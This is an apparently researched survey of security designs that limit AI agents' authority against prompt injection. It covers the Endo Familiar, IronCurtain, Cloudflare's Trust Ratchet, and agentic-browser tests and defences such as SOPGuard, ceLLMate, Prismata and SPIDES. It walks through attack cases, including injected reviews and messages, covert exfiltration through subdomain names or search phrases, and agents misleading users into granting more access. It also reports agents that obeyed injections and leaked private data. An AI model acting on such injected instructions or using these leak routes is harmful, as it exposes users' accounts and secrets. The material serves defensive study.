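Kowal's plan initially lets the agent save references under names, exchange messages with the user, ask for more capabilities, ask to run code, and use one worker process. The agent also has to request a web address and a credential for the model's provider, so the Familiar doesn't remove credentials altogether. A provider that runs the model on its own servers also receives whatever the agent shows the model. Kowal suggested considering the interface of Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer.

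The Endo daemon, a background program, manages these workers. Its npm page describes a public side, where a guest program can make a request, and a private side, where the user has to answer it. An agent can ask for a folder repeatedly, but it can't use the public side to approve its own request.

### Pet names and revocation

Users refer to capabilities by pet names, which they choose themselves, as they do with the names in a phone's contact list. Unlike the name of Tymshare's billing file, a pet name works only in the list that contains it. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to open `tax-2026`, and the Endo agent has saved nothing under that name, the name doesn't refer to anything the agent can open.

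Users revoke a capability by deleting its names. Once no chain of names leads from the user to an object, the daemon cancels the object and anything built from it. Kowal's *feat(daemon): Reaper* (2026) proposed the code for this in February, and it was still awaiting acceptance in March.

The daemon shuts down any worker that holds a revoked reference, and restarts objects that the user has marked to keep running. Kowal thought that cutting off the references would be enough for security, but that programmers would then write elaborate code to handle references that stopped working and to get new ones. With the shutdowns, programmers have to write programs that can survive a restart, and a program may lose its state, as in one of Kowal's tests, where a counter starts again from the beginning.

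Revoking access by deleting names can also mislead users. Suppose a user deletes the name `project`, but the agent has saved the same folder under another name. The agent retains access as long as the user keeps the agent, because a chain of names still leads from the user through the agent to the folder. Kowal acknowledges that users will need a way to inspect these chains. Endo's interface did not yet support this well enough for him to write a tutorial on revocation.

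Endo can also pass references between machines. According to Endo's code repository, its Capability Transfer Protocol lets a program send messages to an object on another computer and receive the answers later. A user could give a colleague's agent the read-only view of a folder without giving it a password to the computer that holds the folder.

Revocation may not work as well between machines. In *Formula graph design and gc* (2026), kumavis drafted a description of how the daemon tracks references, then posted an AI model's review of it. According to the review, the code closes connections only if they belong to workers, so other connections to a revoked object may stay open. The review also found that objects that refer to each other in a circle could, in theory, survive after the user deletes every name for them. The daemon also cancels the revoked object, so an open connection may be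 useless to whoever holds it. But none of the nine tests Kowal lists checks revocation from a second machine.

### What an injection could still do

If the agent's first document contains an injection and the model obeys it, the agent still can't open the user's mailbox or read other folders, because it has no references to them. It can therefore do much less damage than the email assistant could.

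However, the agent can still misuse the folder. If it holds the writable version, it can delete files or change a figure in a spreadsheet.

The agent can also mislead the user. It might write a false summary, or claim that it needs the tax folder to finish the job. The daemon will correctly wait for an answer, but the user will decide based on text the attacker may have influenced. This is probably the attacker's best way to gain more power.

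The agent can leak what it has read through any capability that sends information out. A function for sending mail is an obvious example, but a folder can do the same. If a cloud service copies the folder to a colleague's computer, the agent can disclose a secret by saving it in that folder. Endo's record of references wouldn't show this route, because the copying happens outside Endo.

The Familiar's makers have demonstrated it but report no attack tests, so it can't be compared with the AgentDojo results for CaMeL and Progent. A useful test would have to include people and measure how often they grant a manipulated agent's requests. It would also have to measure how much work an unmanipulated agent finishes when it starts with a single document.

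### IronCurtain keeps the keys outside

IronCurtain, by Niels Provos, also runs code written by a model, but controls it differently. Provos released it in February 2026, after OpenClaw, an assistant that people could direct through WhatsApp, had become popular. According to *IronCurtain*, researchers had found more than 40,000 exposed OpenClaw installations leaking API keys, credentials and private conversations.

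The model writes TypeScript, which is JavaScript with added type information, and IronCurtain runs it in a V8 isolate without access to files or the network. The code can only call functions that correspond to tools, such as `gmail.sendEmail`. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), a separate trusted process checks each call against rules, as Progent does, and then allows it, denies it or asks the user.

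The tool servers and the trusted process hold the passwords and tokens. Some agents, such as Claude Code, need a full command shell, so IronCurtain runs them in a container with no network connection of its own. The container holds a correctly formatted fake key for the model's provider. When the agent contacts the model, a proxy outside the container replaces the fake key with the real one. If an injection gets the agent to reveal its key, the attacker gets only the fake one.

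But an agent that may call `gmail.sendEmail` can misuse the account without the mail password, because the tool server will use the password for it. In IronCurtain, the model can try to call any tool in its interface, so safety depends on the rules, whereas an Endo agent has no mail function to call until somebody gives it one.

Users write IronCurtain's rules as a "constitution" in plain English. They might let the agent use the version-control program git on their own computer, but require approval before it sends anything to a remote server. A model turns this into fixed rules that allow `git_status` and ask the user about `git_push`. IronCurtain then generates test cases, runs them against the rules and has a model repair failures, for up to two rounds. If the rules still fail, it rejects them. IronCurtain's README warns that the translation can still be wrong and tells users to check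 the result, so writing in plain English doesn't spare them that work.

An optional second model can approve some calls for the user. It sees only the user's own words and a cleaned description of the call. For example, it approves a push if the user has written something like "push my changes to origin". IronCurtain's terminal program has a mode that captures such instructions as the user types them, before they enter the agent's container, so the agent can't forge them. This addresses the weakness Iyer and Suresh Babu found, where injected text could imitate a user's confirmation.

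IronCurtain is a research prototype, but its sandbox, rule checks, separation of credentials and audit log all work. The README lists several gaps. A flaw in V8 could let code escape the isolate, and IronCurtain doesn't inspect what the agent sends through an allowed call. Its rules also don't cover the agent's long-term memory, so an injection could save an instruction there for a later session.

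IronCurtain's project site lists per-task permissions as a planned feature. If a user asked the agent to organise a folder by topic, IronCurtain would let it read and move files for that task but not send email. This would bring it closer to the Familiar, although a model would infer the permissions from the request, whereas the Familiar's user hands them over. Provos has also considered tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, but hasn't built this. He expects it to be extremely difficult once a model has summarised the data.

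### Semgrep's expiring tokens

Endo's references work between programs that use its protocol, but most tool servers identify the user and then accept any call that user is allowed to make. In January 2026, Semgrep's essay proposed changing this with an extension to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

A server would first list the kinds of access it can grant. Before using a tool, the agent would request one of these, state its purpose, and limit the request to certain files, certain operations and a period of time. The server would then issue a token covering only what the grant, the request and its own policy all allow. Each later call would have to identify the token that authorised it, and the server would reject any call outside that token's limits.

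An agent that passed work to another agent could request a narrower token for the second agent. In Semgrep's example, an agent with access to a folder of quarterly reports gets a token for just one report that expires sooner. The server has to support this restriction, whereas a program using Endo can create a read-only view itself by wrapping an object. But tokens let the agents and servers use any programming language.

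Semgrep's example works because the agent requests a token for reading before it reads the injection. An agent that has already obeyed an injection could request a token for deleting files and give "remove duplicates" as its purpose. The server would have to decide whether the user wanted the deletion, but the stated purpose would come from the manipulated agent. Semgrep suggests that a stated purpose could help a human approve requests, but doesn't require the server to check that purpose against the user's original words.

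The proposed transition has a gap too. In its second phase, servers would accept tokens, but calls without one would still run with the agent's old, broad authority. A prompt-injected agent could then avoid its token's limits by leaving the token out. The protection would start only in the third phase, when servers would reject calls without a token, and even then older services could keep a "legacy" grant with full access.

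Semgrep suggests existing token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuit, which let a holder add restrictions to a token. The negotiation between agents and servers is only a proposal, and Semgrep reports no implementation or tests.

### Cloudflare's one-way ratchet

An expiry time removes a power after a set number of minutes, whatever the agent has done. Cloudflare, a network and security company, proposed removing powers in response to events instead. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. Before a task starts, a policy lists events and the powers the agent will lose after each one. The agent can't regain those powers during the same task.

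Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. At the start, it may also open support cases with the processor. The task then runs as follows:

1. The agent requests the processor's report. The policy classifies the report as protected, so the software around the model holds it back.
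2. That software removes access to the processor and its support desk, and the network closes any affected connections. The model receives the report only after every component has confirmed the change.
3. The agent reads the ledgers. One contains an injection telling it to attach the full account history to a support case.
4. The agent tries to open the case, but it no longer has that power. A direct connection to the support desk fails as well.

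The software has to remove the powers before the model sees the report, because an agent can send data out faster than a person can react. Other work may still be running with the old permissions, so the software cancels it or waits for it to finish. If any component fails to confirm the change, the model doesn't get the report.

Dongol's fence removes tools when the agent first reads untrusted text, whereas in Silverlock's example the trigger is protected data. An agent that read an injection before the report would still have access to the support desk. It could open a false support case, though it would not yet have the report or the ledgers to leak. The ratchet mainly protects secrets and does less to prevent harmful actions that reveal nothing.

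The agent can still post its summary, but only to the finance channel and only as a status and some totals, with no free text. An injection could make it post a wrong total, or perhaps one that hides a few digits of an account number. The damage would be limited because the model can't choose another recipient.

Under Silverlock's rules, nobody can restore a power during the task, even if the agent gives a good reason. This prevents a tired employee from agreeing to a persuasive request, which the Familiar's agent can always make. But if the agent finds an error in the ledger and needs the support desk, somebody has to authorise a new task. Any protected data that the new task receives keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step removes them.

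Parts of the design already exist as standards. One standard lets a server issue a token limited to certain resources, and another ties a token to a secret key so a thief can't use the token without the key. The ratchet and the coordination between its components are architectural requirements, not existing standards. Silverlock reports no trials.

Silverlock also says that nobody can yet comfortably promise safe access control for an agent shared by several people. Suppose Alice may see the company's revenue but Bob may not. Once the agent has read the figures for Alice, they are in the model's context, so revoking the agent's access to the revenue file when Bob asks a question is too late.

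## Browser agents and the web's own boundaries between sites

Unlike the Endo Familiar's agent, which starts with access to one document, an agent built into a browser starts with access to every account the user is logged in to. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Gemini in Google's Chrome can read pages, click and type for the user. The browser attaches the user's cookies to the agent's requests, so a bank's website treats the agent as the user.

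The same-origin rule, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, does little to prevent misuse of this power. It stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but it has never stopped a person from copying something on one site and pasting it into another. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) that an agent automates this copying. Text the agent reads on the bank's page stays in its history, and the agent can later type that text into a form on a stranger's page. The rule doesn't block this because no script has read another site's page.

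### Old web flaws in new browsers

In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits described attacks on several browsers of this kind. It did not name them, because the makers had declined to coordinate the disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat, the outside servers that run the model, the sites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Trouble starts when data moves between these zones without a check, which can happen in four ways:

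| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| INJECTION | Text from outside enters the chat |
| CTX_IN | Private data from one of the user's sites enters the chat |
| REV_CTX_IN | Something in the chat changes the user's logins or browsing history |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat leaves in a request |

Injection alone made an agent give false answers. Injection combined with CTX_OUT made the agent leak the user's chat to an attacker. When the attacker also got the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, the agent leaked private data from that site.

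This last attack resembles cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's cookies attached. Trail of Bits also demonstrated a form of stored XSS. It sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent leaked names and snippets from other conversations. Another attack silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information.

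Limiting the agent to well-known sites did not block every way to send data out. The researchers could still hide data in the name of a non-existent subdomain of a permitted site, or in an unusual search phrase whose use they could monitor.

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin rule to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it contained one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody could determine which origin had influenced the model.

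The proposed rule is simple and would stop most of these attacks, but it would also block much of what people want a browser agent to do. To compare laptops from three shops and save the results in an online notebook, for example, the agent needs to read several sites and write to another. The rule would still allow the Instagram attack if the agent sent the stolen names through Instagram's own chat, since only one origin would be involved.

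As a quicker fix, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. The agent then has no logged-in accounts to misuse, but the user has to log in again for any task that needs an account.

### Independent tests of agentic browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. Their results varied widely:

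| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
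| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four can both read another site's content and type it somewhere else, so only the model's resistance to prompt injection protects the user from cross-site theft. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out such thefts on Atlas, using a page to steal the contents of a frame inside it and a frame to steal from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying, because many sensitive sites block other sites from loading them in frames, while ordinary pages often contain frames with advertisements.

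The other three agents refused the researchers' simple injected instructions. Claude for Chrome could do the most harm if a better attack succeeded, because it could run JavaScript inside pages and frames from any site. It would also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

Wang and colleagues built a larger test, SOPBench, from imitation web pages. The agent first handled private information on one page, then visited another that contained an injected request for that information. Atlas with GPT-5.5 copied the exact information into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet did so about as often with each of three models.

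Some leaks happened without an attacker. The researchers put a private page in a frame inside a public one and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarize everything and post the summary. BrowserOS included the private data every time.

They then added a check called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It records the origin of everything the agent reads and asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into another. SOPGuard eliminated the leaks on SOPBench and made tasks take about 2% to 6% longer. But the agent's own model decides which earlier pages a new piece of text came from, so these labels are less dependable than CaMeL's, which an interpreter assigns by following the program.

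### What Google and OpenAI limit

Google announced its own limits on Chrome's agent in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of sites for each task, called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may read, click and type on sites on the second. If a page contains a frame from a site on neither list, the model doesn't see the frame. A separate component decides which sites are relevant without reading any web content, so a malicious page can't directly make it add a site.

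If an attacker takes over an agent that is buying groceries, the agent can't open the user's bank website. But it can still move data from any site it is allowed to read to any site it is allowed to write to. Chrome therefore also uses a second model, which receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto it, and the agent asks the user before steps such as payments.

Parker acknowledged that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This may explain why Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites in the University of Washington test a few weeks later. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again said that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, but gave no details about separate lists for reading and writing.

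Atlas has a broader control that lets the user choose whether the agent works logged in or logged out. Working logged out resembles Trail of Bits' separate browser, but Atlas remembers the choice, so a user who logs the agent in for one task may forget to log it out for the next. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that training can't fully protect a model from injections, which makes limits outside the model more important. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks.

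### A shop page with reviews

All these limits treat a site as a single source, but one page can contain text from several authors. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, use the example of a shop page for a pair of earphones:

| Part of the page | Who wrote it | Should it influence a purchase? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price | The shop | Yes | Anyone |
| Latest review | A stranger | Only as an opinion | Anyone |
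| Last digits of the saved card | The shop | Yes | The user and the shop |

All three parts have the same origin. If the browser trusts that origin, a review containing an injection can make the agent buy something or publish the card details in a reply. If the browser distrusts it, the user has to approve every purchase, even those that no review has influenced. An advertisement in a frame is easier to handle because it has its own origin.

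Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard on two tasks, and it made a different mistake on each. In the first, the agent had to find a product on a deals site and look it up on a shopping search engine. Sending the product's name from one site to the other was harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. In the second, a malicious message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

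### ceLLMate: checking requests to the server

The version of CaMeL for computer screens had trouble applying policies to clicks, because a click's position doesn't show what the click will do. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *CELLMATE* that blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. When they stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

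The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends to a site's server. Placing an order on a shop's site produces the same kind of request no matter how the agent reached the button. A site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list that gives each important request a name, such as `ViewCart` or `PlaceOrder`. The developers or another trusted party then write rules using those names.

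Suppose the user asks the agent to buy earphones on a particular site for under $50. A model reads this request and the descriptions of the site's rules, but no web pages, and selects the fewest rules that the task needs:

```
allow ViewCart
allow UpdateCart
allow PlaceOrder when totalAmount <= 50
```

The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension enforces it for the whole task. An injection in a review can't make the agent change the account's password, because no rule allows that request. It also can't send the agent to the user's mailbox on another site. Unlike Progent's rules, ceLLMate can count requests, so it can block a second $49 order.

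This is easier for the model than Progent's approach, where it has to write the rules itself. Claude Opus 4.5 selected the right rules for 148 of 149 shopping tasks, and all three models tested were right more than 94% of the time in every category. They made more mistakes when they also had to fill in details such as a price limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the rules and the details right in 26 of 32 shopping tasks.

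Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement on the assumption that an attacker had already taken over the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens, and ran them under rules that allowed the agent only to read and write GitLab issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It slowed a series of page loads by 7.25% with a sitemap of 100 entries and by 15% with 300. These delays are small compared with the time a model takes to choose each action.

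The test left out attacks that use only permitted requests. If the user lets the agent post comments, ceLLMate doesn't check whether a comment contains a secret or whether an injection caused it. Meng and colleagues also did not measure how many tasks an agent completes under these rules.

The biggest obstacle is that every site needs a sitemap, because without one ceLLMate can't distinguish a request that places an order from any other request. The researchers wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 of GitLab's functions, and somebody would have to update it whenever those functions changed. Users also have to name the site they want, because ceLLMate gives the agent no access if their instructions are too vague.

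### Prismata: labels without the site's help

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to work on sites whose developers do nothing. A model can usually recognise a review on a page, but if it reads the review to label it, an injection in the review can influence the label. The defence avoids this by using the page's structure.

A web page is a tree of nested elements. The button for changing a password might be inside a settings menu, which is inside the page's header. For each button, link or text field, Prismata gives a model only the user's task and the elements on the path to it from the top of the tree. The model then decides whether the task requires that button, link or field. If the user wants to order a bow tie, the model disables the password button. A malicious review can't change that decision because it is on another branch of the tree, so the model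 never receives it.

Some buttons, such as the reply button under a review, are inside a stranger's content. Prismata therefore also labels each part of the page by source: the site's developers, its users, sellers on its marketplace, or outside companies such as advertisers. It works down the page's tree of elements one level at a time and sets each label before reading the next level. A heading such as "Customer Reviews", or a developer's name for a block, such as `review-card`, usually comes before the review. Once the model has recognised the block, Prismata gives everything inside it the same label.

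Another model, which sees only the task, decides which sources are necessary. Prismata removes content from the others. If the task requires reviews, the agent can read them but can't click or type inside them. An element's final permission is the stricter of the two results:

```
permission = min(needed for the task, allowed for its source)
```

Ordinary code then hides the forbidden parts from the agent and rejects any action on them.

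The method fails if a stranger's text lies on the path to a button and nothing earlier on the path shows where that text came from. To find out how often this happens, Villa and colleagues used models to label 5,664 real pages. Of 90,408 pieces of outside content, 1,086 contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier clue. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and following a link should not change anything on a well-built site, which leaves 15 serious cases.

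The main security test used three kinds of malicious pop-up on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the pop-up:

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed without attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

A smaller test used adaptive pop-up attacks. They succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without Prismata, depending on the kind of pop-up, and never with it. But the test had only 20 tasks for each of the three kinds. Even if all 60 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5%. Prismata should also do best against pop-ups like these, since few tasks need anything inside an advertisement.

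Prismata raised the cost of running the models for 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62. The increase would have been larger if it had not been able to reuse many of its labels. The models' total working time rose about two and a half times, although some requests ran in parallel.

Prismata handles only text, so an attack hidden in an image could get past it. It also can't stop a fake review from persuading the agent to buy a bad bow tie, because the task requires the agent to read reviews and place an order.

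### SPIDES: labels from the site's developers

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on developers to label the parts of their pages in the HTML. Each label records whether the site vouches for the content and which sites may receive it. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels can be trusted, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

As in FIDES, the agent first sees variable names in place of untrusted or private content and can ask to see their contents. On the shop page, it would see the earphones' price but only a variable name for the review. If it opened the review, SPIDES would require the user's approval for any later click on a trusted site, because the click might place an order. Typing without submitting is less dangerous, so SPIDES allows it if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, or if the site is allowed to receive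 the data.

This solves both tasks that SOPGuard got wrong. SPIDES let the agent look up the product without approval in 21 of 25 runs. In the attack on the recovery address, the agent could type the address into the profile, because both belonged to the same site. But it couldn't click the button to save the profile, because the malicious message had influenced it.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked imitation websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. For most attacks, they assumed that any model that read an injection would do whatever the attacker wanted. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES completed 86% of the tasks, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent, and roughly doubled the model costs.

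SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, and the tests assumed that the user always recognised an unsafe request. Real users would sometimes approve an attack. Labels could also be wrong or missing, and SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public. If a shop forgot to label its reviews, its customers would still be exposed to the original attack.

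Even correct labels can't distinguish between people who use the same site, because SPIDES identifies recipients by origin. It can record that a social network is allowed to receive the user's recovery address, but it can't record that the address must be kept from the user's friends on that network.
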